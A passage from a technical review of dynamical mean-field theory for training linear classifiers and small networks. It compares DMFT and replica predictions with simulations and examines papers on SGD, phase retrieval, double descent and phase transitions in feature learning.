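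Bao proves for the exponential loss that a rough alignment comes much sooner. In high dimensions, however, the proof typically guarantees a cosine of only $\sqrt{\gamma_0}$, where $\gamma_0$ is the largest achievable margin relative to the length of the inputs. This cosine is about 0.16 for the running example at $d=500$. The replica equations imply a much better alignment. The first gradient step from zero has a cosine of $R\sqrt{1+\Delta/\alpha}$ with the fully trained weights, where $R$ is the cosine between the trained weights and the true direction. For the maximum-margin classifier, $R\approx0.68$, so the first step's cosine with the trained weights is 0.76. The weights turn only about 40 degrees after the first step, but the test error rises from 0.103 to 0.167 as they do.

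The unpenalised runs therefore test DMFT before convergence and provide little evidence about the end point. The run with $\lambda=1$ is more useful for a static comparison because the penalty shrinks the distance to the minimiser by at least a fifth at every step, so the starting weights have almost no effect after 50 steps. Solving the three replica equations for the logistic loss at $\lambda=1$ gives a test error of about 0.105. The DMFT curve has to end at this value, so its match with the simulation late in training also checks the replica calculation.

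Simulations can also fit the classifier with a standard solver instead of gradient descent. Huang and Zeng do this in their L1 comparison, where averaging over 500 data sets per setting makes the random error in the simulated accuracy about 22 times smaller than in a single fit.

### Small batches

Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested logistic regression with labels from a noisy teacher. They used 2,048 examples in 1,024 dimensions, batches of ten, a small ridge penalty and several learning rates. The noise flips about 3% of the labels, which sets a floor for the test error. For each learning rate they trained on ten independent data sets and plotted the average errors with a band of one standard deviation. They report good agreement with the predicted training and test errors at every learning rate.

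The predictions in this comparison come from the Brownian approximation, while the simulations use SGD itself. Since the two have different limits for the logistic loss, their agreement here means the difference is too small to see at these learning rates. The agreement also lends some support to the heuristic treatment of labels that jump at a threshold.

The two descriptions clearly differ in Fan and Wang's experiments in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*. They trained regression models rather than classifiers. The model applies a nonlinear function to a linear output, and a teacher of the same form generates the noisy targets. They used 8,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, with one example per step and a large learning rate of 3. After four passes over the data, they switched to gradient flow and ran it to convergence.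 All curves are averages over ten runs.

When the nonlinear function is the hyperbolic tangent, SGD and its Brownian approximation diverge during the four passes, but gradient flow then makes their overlaps and weight lengths agree again. With a sine, the difference remains after gradient flow. SGD ends with a higher overlap with the teacher and shorter weights, as DMFT predicts, so the two methods have settled in local minima of different quality. A possible reason is that one update can shift an example's linear output by up to 3, almost half a period of the sine. Such a shift can move the example to another branch of the sine, whereas the hyperbolic tangent has only one branch.

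Fan and Wang conclude that SGD can also reach different minima than gradient flow does. But these two experiments compare SGD only with its Brownian approximation, and the gradient-flow phase starts from the weights where each method stopped. A direct test would start full-batch training and SGD from the same weights and let both converge.

Their other simulations check two of the limits from the theory. Runs with one example per step and runs with about 20 follow nearly the same curve when they have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. In 4,000 dimensions, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 20 brings multi-pass SGD close to one-pass training.

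### Symmetric starts

For some data models, DMFT predicts that a randomly initialised classifier never learns, although in practice it does. Mignacco and colleagues study such a case with three clusters. Half the examples come from a cluster centred at zero and have the label −1. The other half come from clusters at $v/\sqrt d$ and $-v/\sqrt d$ and have the label +1. No plane can separate these classes, so the classifier predicts +1 when the size of its output $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ exceeds a threshold of 0.7. The weights $w$ and $-w$ give identical predictions, and the training objective is not convex.

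When $m=0$, the output has the same distribution for all three clusters. If a fraction $p$ of the outputs exceeds the threshold in absolute value, the classifier misclassifies a fraction $p$ of the central cluster and $1-p$ of the outer ones, so the total error is one half for any $p$. By symmetry, the expected gradient along $v$ is also zero. Since a random start has $m=0$ in the limit, the predicted error stays at 50% for any fixed training time. Someone who knew the centres could achieve an error of about 1.8% at the noise variance of 0.05 used in these simulations.

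In finite dimensions, the starting overlap is small but not zero, and training amplifies it. Mignacco and colleagues therefore start the DMFT equations from the average overlap at the dimension $d$ used in the simulations. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the signed average is zero, and they presumably use the average absolute value, $\sqrt{2\omega/(\pi d)}$. With $\omega=1$, this is 0.036 in 500 dimensions and 0.008 in 10,000.

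With this correction, theory and simulation agree well at long times for $d$ between 500 and 10,000. They differ slightly at intermediate times, but the difference shrinks as $d$ grows. Linearising the equations around $m=0$ at $\alpha=2$ gives an initial growth rate of about 1.2 per unit of time for full-batch training. At a learning rate of 0.2, the smaller starting overlap at $d=10{,}000$ therefore delays learning by only about seven steps compared with $d=500$.

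A theory started from a single average overlap cannot reproduce every run, however large $d$ is, because the size of a random initial overlap varies widely relative to its mean. This variation alone makes individual runs learn about five steps earlier or later. The noise in the training set adds a push along $v$ that is also of order $1/\sqrt d$, which the corrected equations omit. Starting the theory from each run's own overlap would remove the main source of the scatter between runs.

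In the same three-cluster model, smaller batches and larger ridge penalties have similar effects. Compared with full-batch training at $\alpha=3$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $d=5000$, the weights stay shorter if the batch fraction is reduced to 0.3 or 0.2, or if the penalty $\lambda$ is raised to 0.2 or 0.3. By the formula for the average update, these batch fractions correspond to penalties of 0.33 and 0.5.

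### How close the agreement is

Some disagreement is unavoidable because each simulation uses a single random training set. For the averaging classifier with $\alpha=2$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $d=500$, the test error varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The training error varies by about 0.007, since it is the fraction misclassified among only 1,000 examples. Measuring the test error on 1,000 fresh examples would add a random error of about 0.01. Computing it from $m$ and $C$ with the exact formula avoids this.

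Solving the DMFT equations numerically introduces error from the sampled histories and can introduce error from the time step. A time step equal to the learning rate, which Mignacco and colleagues use, adds no error because the equations that Gerbelot and colleagues proved describe discrete gradient steps exactly. A continuous-time solution would approximate these steps poorly at a learning rate of 0.2. For squared loss in the running example, gradient flow reaches an overlap of about 0.29 at time 0.2, while a single gradient step reaches 0.40.

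The equations for small batches describe continuous time, so solving them in steps of 0.05, as both 2026 papers do, introduces a discretisation error. Repeating the calculation with half the step would show how large the error is.

All three groups judge the agreement by eye and describe it as good, close or perfect, but don't report the size of the remaining difference. Mignacco and colleagues show error bars in only one plot, for $d=10{,}000$. In Nishiyama and Imaizumi's settings, averaging over ten runs leaves a random error of roughly 0.0015 in a training error near 0.05, and the solver adds about 0.0024. An error of 0.005 in the theory could therefore easily go unnoticed.

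A stricter test would fix several training times in advance and report the average difference between prediction and simulation at each, with its standard error. Repeating this at larger $d$ would show whether the difference tends to zero. The spread between runs should halve each time $d$ quadruples, except where a symmetric start makes the timing random.

Comparing the distribution of training margins would also help, because incorrect equations can give the right averages, as the Brownian approximation does for squared loss.

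## Non-convex losses and long training

The simulations confirm the DMFT equations only for the training times they cover. With a convex loss and a ridge penalty, longer training approaches the classifier that the replica method describes. With a non-convex loss, the replica method describes the lowest loss that any weights can achieve, but gradient descent may converge to a higher one.

### From the training equations to the replica equations

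The cavity argument leads to the replica equations if, late in training, the correlation function $C(t,t')$ converges to a constant $C$, the responses add up to a finite $V$, and the influence of the starting weights fades.

The margin of a training example is then $r=\mathcal P_\gamma(h)$ with $\gamma=\Delta V$, and setting the change in the weight to zero gives

$$w = V\big(u-\alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r)]\,v\big),\qquad \frac1V=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\Delta}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E[1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h)].$$

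Multiplying the second equation by $V$ gives the third replica equation. Averaging $wv$ and $w^2$ gives the other two, because $-\gamma\ell'(r)$ is the displacement $\mathcal P_\gamma(h)-h$.

Celentano and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. If the processes and responses converge exponentially fast, their limits satisfy the stationary equations. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, these equations have a single solution, which describes the minimiser. They prove exponential convergence for a convex loss with a ridge penalty, and also without a penalty if the loss is strongly convex and $\alpha>1$. The second case covers squared loss in the running example at $\lambda=0$. It excludes the unpenalised logistic loss, even on data that no plane can separate, because the curvature of that loss approaches zero at large margins. The proof uses exponential convergence to control the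 sums over the past, though a slower rate may be enough for the result.

Each of the conditions can fail. With squared loss, no penalty and $\alpha<1$, the response never fades completely, so $V$ is infinite. With the unpenalised logistic loss on separable data, the weights never stop growing. With a non-convex loss, the weights can stay bounded but never settle.

### Two distant times as two replicas

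Training with thermal noise makes the connection to replicas more direct. Langevin dynamics adds independent noise of variance $2T\eta$ to every weight at each step, where $T$ is the temperature. With small steps and enough time, it samples weights from the Gibbs distribution with $\beta=1/T$. At equilibrium, the correlation and response functions depend only on the time difference $\tau$, a property called time-translation invariance, and they satisfy

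$$T\,\chi(\tau)=-\frac{dC(\tau)}{d\tau}.$$

This is the fluctuation-dissipation relation. It says that we can predict how the weights respond to a small push by watching how their spontaneous fluctuations die out. Integrating over all $\tau$ gives

$$C(0)-C(\infty)=TV .$$

The same equation appears in the replica calculation, where the overlap of a copy with itself exceeds its overlap with another copy by $V/\beta$. Two snapshots of one classifier taken far apart in time correspond to two independent copies trained on the same data.

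In *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*, Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025) proved such a correspondence for Bayesian linear regression. They show that approximate time-translation invariance is enough to recover the replica-symmetric equations from DMFT. A log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees exponentially fast convergence to the Gibbs distribution, is sufficient for this invariance. The inequality holds when the log-density is concave, and also in some non-concave cases with enough label noise or enough examples, so agreement does not require convexity. Their argument also gives a new proof of the replica formula under this condition, starting from the dynamics.

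### The order of limits

DMFT takes $d$ to infinity first, then lets the training time grow. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, the order of the limits does not matter because the guaranteed convergence rate does not depend on $d$.

Without a penalty, the required time can depend on $d$. For squared loss at $\alpha=1$, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is of order $1/d^2$, so in 1,000 dimensions the slowest direction takes on the order of a million units of time to converge. DMFT has no such cutoff, and its weights keep growing indefinitely.

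The discrepancy is much larger when barriers separate regions of low loss. At finite $d$, Langevin dynamics eventually crosses them and samples the whole Gibbs distribution, but a crossing can take a time exponential in $d$. If $d$ goes to infinity before the training time does, Langevin dynamics never crosses them. Gradient descent with small steps has no noise, so it can't cross barriers in any dimension.

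No general theorem covers the range in between. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) states that DMFT has been proved valid for training times that stay fixed or grow very slowly with the dimension, and that the conditions under which it holds for longer times are an open problem. The paper's own theory covers longer training times, and at fixed times it coincides with DMFT when the sample ratio is large.

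### A perceptron with negative margins

The perceptron with random labels shows how replica symmetry breaks. It has $n$ Gaussian inputs of unit variance, labels chosen by coin flips, and weights constrained to $\|w\|^2=d$, and every margin must be at least $\kappa$. Agoritsas and colleagues derived their training equations for a model of this type. A natural loss is the sum of $\tfrac12\max(0,\kappa-v)^2$ over the examples, where $v$ is an example's margin. This loss is zero exactly when every margin is at least $\kappa$.

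For $\kappa\ge0$ this is in effect a convex problem, since we can allow shorter weight vectors without making the task easier. For $\kappa<0$ the zero vector satisfies every margin constraint, so allowing shorter vectors would make the task trivial and we have to keep the length fixed. Each example then excludes a cap smaller than half the sphere, and the region left after removing many such caps need not be convex or even connected.

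Replica symmetry puts the largest feasible sample ratio at $\alpha\,\mathbb E[(\kappa-h)_+^2]=1$, with $h$ standard normal. This is the maximum-margin condition from the proofs section, without a signal. At this ratio the proximal step lifts every margin below $\kappa$ to $\kappa$, so the stability condition reads $\alpha\,\mathrm{Prob}(h<\kappa)<1$. The numbers are easy to evaluate:

| Required margin $\kappa$ | Largest $\alpha$ under replica symmetry | $\alpha\,\mathrm{Prob}(h<\kappa)$ |
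| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4.77 | 1.47 |
| −1 | 13.3 | 2.11 |

The replica-symmetric solution is stable for positive margins, marginally stable at zero margin, where Gardner's limit is 2, and unstable for negative margins. This follows from the third replica equation, which sets $\lambda V$ equal to one minus the last column, where $\lambda$ is now the multiplier that holds the length of the weight vector fixed. For negative $\kappa$ this multiplier is negative, so its term in the objective favours larger weights and makes the objective non-convex. By Gordon's inequality, 4.77 is still an upper bound on the limit at $\kappa=-0.5$, but the true limit is lower.

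Once replica symmetry breaks, a single number no longer describes the overlap between copies. The overlap of two weight vectors drawn from the Gibbs distribution depends on whether they lie in the same low-lying region or in different ones. In the simplest scheme, due to Giorgio Parisi, the copies form groups, with one overlap inside a group and a smaller one between groups. Repeating the grouping infinitely many times replaces the single overlap with a distribution of overlaps.

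Broken replica symmetry does not by itself stop gradient descent from finding a global minimum, because the Gibbs distribution covers all solutions and gradient descent only has to find one. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Dynamical mean field theory for confluent tissues models and beyond*, solved the DMFT equations for a model of tissue whose cells leave no gaps. The model has a zero-temperature transition beyond which replica symmetry breaks. The transition did not affect gradient descent, which still reached zero energy, the lowest possible value.

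### Ageing and threshold levels

In a rough landscape, training can slow down indefinitely without stopping. In this behaviour, called ageing, the correlation function depends on the ratio of the two times instead of their difference, so the weights change about as much between times 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10,000 and 20,000. We can infer how long the system has been running from a snapshot of its response, so time-translation invariance never holds, however long training runs.

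To derive the replica equations, we replaced all past slopes by their current value and added up the responses. This step fails in an ageing system. The response to any single old push becomes negligible, but there are so many old pushes that their sum does not. Those pushes came from slopes that differed from the current ones, so no single $V$ can summarise them.

Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found this behaviour in 1993 in the DMFT equations of the spherical $p$-spin model, whose objective is a random polynomial of degree $p$ on a sphere. If the objective is scaled to have variance $1/d$ at any fixed point on the sphere, the maximum of a random cubic is about 1.657, but gradient ascent from a random start approaches only 1.633, called the threshold level. Between the starting value and the threshold, typical stationary points are saddles with many uphill directions, while above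 the threshold they are mostly local maxima. As gradient ascent nears the threshold, the last uphill directions flatten and progress keeps slowing.

For a loss, the replica method with replica symmetry breaking predicts the global minimum, and long-time DMFT predicts a higher value. There are few rigorous results on DMFT in this regime. Fan and colleagues cite results for spherical models with a quadratic objective and some related statistical models, where rotational symmetry makes the equations solvable.

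### What efficient algorithms can reach

A better algorithm might get below gradient descent's threshold. Montanari and Zhou ask which training and test errors polynomial-time algorithms can reach. They assume Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on a few hidden directions, and a fitted model that depends on a few learned directions, so the setting includes classifiers with non-convex losses.

For the global optimum they have a conjecture from the replica method. It involves a function $\mu(t)$ that encodes the distribution of overlaps between near-optimal solutions. Such a function cannot decrease, since it comes from a cumulative distribution, and $\mu=0$ is the replica-symmetric case. The formula becomes manageable when there are very many examples, each with a very weak signal. Let the student be a single neuron whose activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$ (one of a family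 of mutually uncorrelated polynomials of a Gaussian variable), and let the teacher have no component of that degree, so that the student fits pure noise. In the units used above, the conjectured maximum of the correlation between outputs and labels is the smallest value of

$$\frac12\int_0^1\mu(t)\,k t^{k-1}dt+\frac{ck}2+\frac12\int_0^1\frac{dt}{c+\int_t^1\mu(s)\,ds}$$

over $c>0$ and non-decreasing, non-negative $\mu$.

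The paper also proves a theorem about a family of algorithms that run ordinary AMP until it converges, then take many small steps orthogonal to one another. How much each example contributes to a step can depend on that example's whole history. State evolution gives the training and test errors exactly. The best value this family can reach comes from minimising the expression for the global optimum over a larger class of functions, in which $\mu$ may decrease and even be negative. A minimum over a larger class cannot be higher, so the algorithm never beats the global optimum. The two values coincide when the best function in the larger class is non-decreasing.

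In the noise-fitting case, the larger class gives $2\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$. Evaluating both formulas shows how the gap depends on the degree:

| Degree $k$ of the activation | Global optimum (replica) | Reached by the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.657 | 1.633 |
| 4 | 1.794 | 1.732 |
| 10 | 2.135 | 1.897 |

A quadratic activation leads to an eigenvalue problem, which is non-convex but easy to solve. The cubic row has the same two levels as the random cubic, so in this case the better algorithm stops at exactly the same level as gradient ascent.

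The formula for the global optimum is proved only at large $\alpha$, under further conditions that include recovery of the teacher as $\alpha\to\infty$. In that regime, replica symmetry holds and the algorithm reaches the optimum. The value the algorithm achieves is proved at any $\alpha$. For a single learned direction, the link to the larger class of functions is proved as an upper bound on the algorithm's value, and as an equality under extra assumptions. It is expected, but not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm does better. Other researchers have proved matching limits in related spin-glass models for algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data, but Montanari and Zhou do not prove such limits for their problem.

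They also ran projected gradient descent, which rescales the weights to unit length after every step, in 100 dimensions with 20,000 examples. Averages over 100 runs were close to the predictions for their algorithm. This supports the theory as a guide to ordinary training but provides little evidence about the gap. The students were a ReLU neuron (which outputs zero for negative inputs) and neurons whose activations had a linear term plus a quadratic or cubic term. The formulas give no gap for the ReLU and quadratic students. For the cubic student, the gap is probably no larger than the 1.5% in the table, and finite-size effects in 100 dimensions could easily hide it. An activation of degree 10 would be a sharper test.

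Gradient descent does less well on test error, which depends only on the overlap with the teacher. The Bayes-optimal version of AMP, which is not designed to minimise the training loss, achieves a much higher overlap than gradient descent, and the gap grows with the degree and size of the nonlinear term. For these models, getting closer to the global minimum of the loss would be the wrong way to reduce test error.

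### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval has been the usual test case for gradient descent on a rough loss with a real signal. The labels are the absolute values $|w^*\cdot x|/\sqrt d$, so the student can recover the teacher only up to a sign. For noiseless labels and Gaussian weights, the Bayes-optimal error falls to zero at $\alpha=1$, and Barbier and colleagues calculated in 2019 that AMP reaches zero error from about $\alpha=1.13$. Any failure of gradient descent at higher ratios is therefore due to the algorithm, since AMP can recover the teacher efficiently from the same data.

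Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied gradient flow on this problem in 2020. At small sample ratios, it gets stuck in spurious minima with large basins of attraction. Their calculation shows that above a critical ratio, the points where it gets trapped develop a direction of negative curvature towards the teacher. In simulations, gradient flow then stays near these points for a while, leaves along the unstable direction and converges to the teacher. So training can succeed while the landscape still has many bad minima, provided that the ones it reaches are unstable. A count of all minima would not reveal this, nor would a replica calculation of the global minimum loss, which is zero at every $\alpha$ because the teacher fits the labels perfectly.

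In *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (2021), Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová compared gradient descent with ordinary SGD, persistent SGD and Langevin dynamics. The noisy methods recovered the teacher perfectly in settings where gradient descent did not. Their DMFT curves start from weights that already overlap with the teacher, because the sign symmetry would otherwise keep the predicted overlap at zero. Gradient descent sometimes reached a lower test error when its starting weights overlapped less with the teacher.

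*Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal* (2023) applies DMFT to phase retrieval, a related task in which a signal is recovered from random nonlinear measurements. With small enough batches, SGD needs fewer measurements than gradient descent. The thresholds are estimated by fitting a power law to the growth of the recovery time, so they are less certain than the finding that SGD needs fewer measurements. SGD helps in phase retrieval because it leaves bad regions of the loss. A convex loss has no such regions, and for squared loss on round clusters, batch noise only increased the size of the weights in useless directions. Fan and Wang's simulations with a sine output ended in minima of different quality, but they leave the long-time analysis of their SGD equations to future work.

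### Memory of the start in linear regression

Even when the loss is convex, the result of long training can depend on the starting weights. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) argue that this dependence causes the second half of double descent, in which the test error falls again as $d$ rises above $n$, even though the model fits every training label. They study linear regression with a noisy linear teacher and solve the DMFT equations for any starting weights.

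Let $S$ be the mean squared teacher weight, $\omega$ the variance of the starting weights and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. In the notation used here, whose $\alpha$ is the inverse of theirs, the mean squared prediction error on fresh examples after long unpenalised training is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-1/\alpha}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad (1-\alpha)(S+\omega)+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha}\ \ (\alpha<1).$$

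Both expressions diverge at $\alpha=1$, where the error grows like $\sqrt t$. Near this point, the time needed to settle grows like $1/(1-\alpha)^2$. Simulations with 1,000 examples agree with the formulas.

For $\alpha<1$, the response levels off at $1-\alpha$. Li and Goldenfeld call this broken ergodicity, because the weights do not change along directions without data, so training can explore only part of the weight space. They compare the lasting response to the persistent current in a superconductor. They also report that the fluctuation-dissipation relation holds for $\alpha>1$ and fails for $\alpha<1$, and conclude that confinement near the initial weights limits how much noise the model fits.

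The error formulas and the plateau are sound, but the explanation is weaker. Memory of the initial weights raises the error by $(1-\alpha)\omega$, so the best initialization has $\omega=0$. The error falls after the peak because of the other term, the $\sigma^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ that fitting the noise adds to the mean squared weight. This term is $\sigma^2$ at $\alpha=0.5$ but only $0.11\,\sigma^2$ at $\alpha=0.1$, because with more dimensions the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights.

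A tiny ridge penalty $\lambda$ makes the minimiser unique and removes any dependence on the initialisation after a time of order $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda\to0$, the final error still tends to the formula for $\alpha<1$ with $\omega=0$, including the peak and second descent, so the improvement does not require broken ergodicity. In the setting $S=\sigma^2=1$, which Li and Goldenfeld use in their main comparison, the error for $\alpha<1$ never drops below 2, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

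The fluctuation-dissipation argument is also flawed because it assumes time-translation invariance, with half the initial mean squared distance from the teacher as an effective temperature. In the paper's small-step limit, training is gradient flow without thermal noise, and the part of the correlation inherited from the initial condition is $(S+\omega)\int\rho(x)\,e^{-x(t+t')}dx$, where $\rho$ is the density of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. This part depends on the sum of the two times, whereas time-translation invariance requires it to depend only on their difference. Late in training the correlation stops changing, and the fluctuation-dissipation relation holds only trivially, with $T=0$, on both sides of the peak. Adding thermal noise produces a real violation for $\alpha<1$, because the weights then diffuse freely along the directions without data, where their response is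 half of what the relation requires.

With a ridge penalty, SGD changes the final error because Li and Goldenfeld's update rule produces a larger effective penalty, $\lambda/b$, as in the two-cluster simulations. They suggest that SGD helps by escaping sharp minima for flatter ones, but penalised least squares has only one minimum.

They think the same transition probably occurs across network architectures and suggest looking for it in random-feature models, but they know of no demonstration. Even changing only the loss complicates the picture. With squared loss, perfect fitting and frozen directions both begin at $\alpha=1$. With the unpenalised logistic loss on the two clusters at $\Delta=0.5$, the classifier fits every training label up to $\alpha\approx6.7$, but frozen directions exist only below $\alpha=1$, and no peak marks that point. The frozen part of the starting weights survives,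 as with squared loss, but it stops affecting predictions because the rest of the weight vector keeps growing.

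## Networks with hidden layers

A hidden layer makes the training objective non-convex, but a small one barely changes the DMFT equations. Take a network with $p$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Each hidden unit $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$, computes a preactivation $w_j\cdot x/\sqrt d$, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation $\sigma$ to it. The output weights $a_j$ combine the results. If the number of hidden units $p$ stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow, the typical weight of the single-layer theory becomes a row of $p$ numbers, one per unit, and the rest of the cavity argument still holds.

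The labels can depend on several hidden directions too. In a multi-index model, the label is a function of $q$ projections $z_i=w_i^*\cdot x/\sqrt d$ of a Gaussian input, possibly with noise. The noiseless teacher-student model is the case $q=1$ with a sign function. The overlap $m$ becomes a $p\times q$ matrix with entries $w_j\cdot w_i^*/d$, and $C$ becomes a $p\times p$ matrix with entries $w_j\cdot w_l/d$. For inputs of unit variance, the preactivations of a typical training example follow

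$$r(t)=h(t)-\eta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)\,\nabla_r\ell(r(s)),$$

which is the single-layer equation with vectors of length $p$ for $r$ and $h$ and a $p\times p$ response $\chi$. Celentano and colleagues proved equations of this kind for gradient flow, and the small-batch theorem also has this matrix form.

A fresh example's preactivations $h$ and true projections $z$ are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance determined by $m$ and $C$. The test error is therefore a probability over $p+q$ Gaussian variables, which can be computed numerically. The training error uses $r$ in place of $h$.

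The three-cluster classifier from the simulations is a small network with one hidden layer. It thresholds the absolute value of a linear output $h$, and $|h|$ is the sum of two ReLU units with weights $w$ and $-w$. For the two clusters of the running example, a hidden layer cannot help much, because simple averaging is Bayes-optimal.

### Directions that one pass misses

How quickly training finds a hidden direction depends on the label function. To state this precisely we need the Hermite polynomials of a standard normal variable $z$, the first three of which are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. For a label $y$ that depends on one projection $z$:

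- The information exponent is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, of a Hermite polynomial that is correlated with $y$.
- The generative exponent is the lowest such degree when we may first replace $y$ by any function $T(y)$.

The label $y=z^3-3z$ is the third Hermite polynomial in $z$, so it is uncorrelated with the first two and its information exponent is 3. But its cube is correlated with $z$, since $\mathbb E[y^3z]=324$, so its generative exponent is 1.

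The number of examples needed for one-pass training with squared loss depends on the information exponent. From a random start, the overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$. With an exponent of 3, the average push on the overlap is proportional to its square, so it starts at order $1/d$. The learning rate must be small enough that the noise from single examples does not outweigh this push. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues showed in 2021 that about $d^2$ examples are then necessary, or roughly a million in 1,000 dimensions.

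Reusing examples gets around this. Consider one hidden unit with $f=\sigma(r)$ and squared loss. In the first step, each example moves the weights along its own input by an amount proportional to $(y-\sigma(h))\,\sigma'(h)$. This is linear in $y$, and $y$ is uncorrelated with $z$, so the overlap stays at zero. But the same step also changes the example's own preactivation, to

$$r(\eta)=h(\eta)+\eta\,\big(y-\sigma(h(0))\big)\,\sigma'(h(0)).$$

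In the second step the push depends on $r(\eta)$ through $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, so it is a nonlinear function of $y$. For most activations it contains a term in $y^3$, which points towards the hidden direction. When $n$ is proportional to $d$, two steps on the same $n$ examples therefore give an overlap of order one with the hidden direction. This overlap comes from the same memory term that causes overfitting in the single-layer model.

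Fan and Wang reach the same conclusion for small batches in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*. When the number of examples is proportional to $d$, the generative exponent determines whether multi-pass SGD can learn the direction. They credit this insight to work by Jason Lee and colleagues and by Yatin Dandi and colleagues.

For classifiers, it matters that the weakness of one-pass training comes partly from the squared loss. The slope of the absolute loss $|y-f|$ depends on the sign of $y-f$, and for the cubic label the average of $\mathrm{sign}(y)\,z$ is about $-0.44$, so even one pass can learn the direction.

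Second, if the label takes only the values $\pm1$, every function of it has the form $a+by$, so transforming the label doesn't help and the two exponents are always equal. For example, let $y=+1$ when $z>1.177$ or $-1.177<z<0$, and $y=-1$ otherwise. The cutoff makes the correlation between $y$ and $z$ vanish, and both exponents are 3. The gap between one pass and many, at least as measured by the exponents, can therefore arise only for labels with more than two values.

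### A threshold for finding hard directions

When the generative exponent is 2 or more, reusing examples for a fixed number of steps does not help either. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study this case by training the hidden weights of a two-layer network on a multi-index model, using full-batch gradient descent from a random start with the output weights fixed.

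Montanari and Wang divide the space of hidden directions into an easy part and a hard part. A direction is hard if the projection onto it averages to zero conditional on the label and the projections onto all the other hidden directions. If the label is symmetric in $z_1$ and $z_2$, for example, the difference $z_1-z_2$ is hard, because swapping the two flips its sign and leaves the label and the other projections unchanged. The sum $z_1+z_2$ is generally easy. Earlier results show that gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang use DMFT to prove that the learned weights have zero overlap with the hard directions after any fixed number of steps, even though the network fits some of the noise in its training set during that time.

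At finite $d$ the overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$ rather than zero, and it can grow if the objective curves downwards in a hard direction. So the question becomes whether the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly that way. For a single hidden unit, up to scaling,

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n G_\mu\,x_\mu x_\mu^\top,$$

where $G_\mu$ is the second derivative of example $\mu$'s loss with respect to its preactivation.

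The $G_\mu$ depend on every input through the weights, so standard random matrix results that assume they are independent of the inputs don't apply directly. The conditioning argument from the proofs about the course of training handles this dependence by showing that the data matrix still acts as fresh noise outside the few directions that training has revealed. Those directions can't change the bulk of the eigenvalues, but they can produce isolated eigenvalues outside it.

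DMFT supplies the joint distribution of $G$ and $z$ for a typical example, which is all that the eigenvalue equations need. Outside the bulk, each possible eigenvalue $\nu$ comes with a number $s$ that solves

$$\nu+\frac1s=\alpha\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{G}{\alpha+Gs}\right].$$

With one hard direction, an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with it sits at $\nu$ if also

$$\nu=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\alpha\,G z^2}{\alpha+Gs}\right],\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \alpha\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{G\,(z^2-1)}{\alpha+Gs}\right]=-\frac1s .$$

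Below the bulk, $s$ is positive, so the last expression must be negative, which requires examples with large $|z|$ to have lower curvature than the others. If $G$ and $z$ are independent, the left side is zero and there is no solution. With unlimited data, $\nu$ is $\mathbb E[Gz^2]$, the average curvature along the true direction. A finite sample spreads out the other eigenvalues, and when $\alpha$ is too small, this one is no longer separate from them.

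The threshold at time $t$ is the smallest $\alpha$ at which a negative eigenvalue of this kind exists. Montanari and Wang prove the result for every fixed $t$, and for the limit of large $t$ if the DMFT process converges. They treat networks with one hidden unit and networks with very many. With many units, the lowest eigenvalues equal those of separate blocks, one for each unit, up to an error of order $1/p$. Intermediate sizes, such as five hidden units, remain open.

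The last step is the conjecture that the large-time threshold determines whether gradient descent eventually learns the direction. Learning would take a time of order $\log d$, during which the overlap grows from $1/\sqrt d$ to order one. DMFT doesn't cover times that grow with $d$, so the evidence for this step comes from simulations.

### Simulations of phase retrieval

The test case is noiseless phase retrieval, with $y=z^2$, whose single direction is hard. Montanari and Wang trained one hidden unit from a random start in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs per setting and at most 1,000 steps per run. They used the Huber loss, which keeps the curvatures bounded because it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They counted a run as a success if the cosine between the final weights and the true direction was at least one half.

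The experiments used two activations: GeLU, which is a smoothed ReLU, and $9(1-e^{-z^2/9})$, which is close to $z^2$ for small $z$. The table gives the predicted threshold at three points in training and the approximate sample ratio at which success became common.

| Activation | Threshold at the start | After 10 steps | Large-time limit | Observed in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
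| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| Nearly quadratic | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

The agreement is impressive for a theory with no free parameters. The large-time values are extrapolated from a fit in $1/t$ to about 25 steps of the DMFT recursion, so their last digit is unreliable. One would also expect some disagreement because $\log d$ is only about 8 in 4,000 dimensions. The overfitting phase and the escape from it are therefore barely separated, and some runs could escape early, while the threshold is still low.

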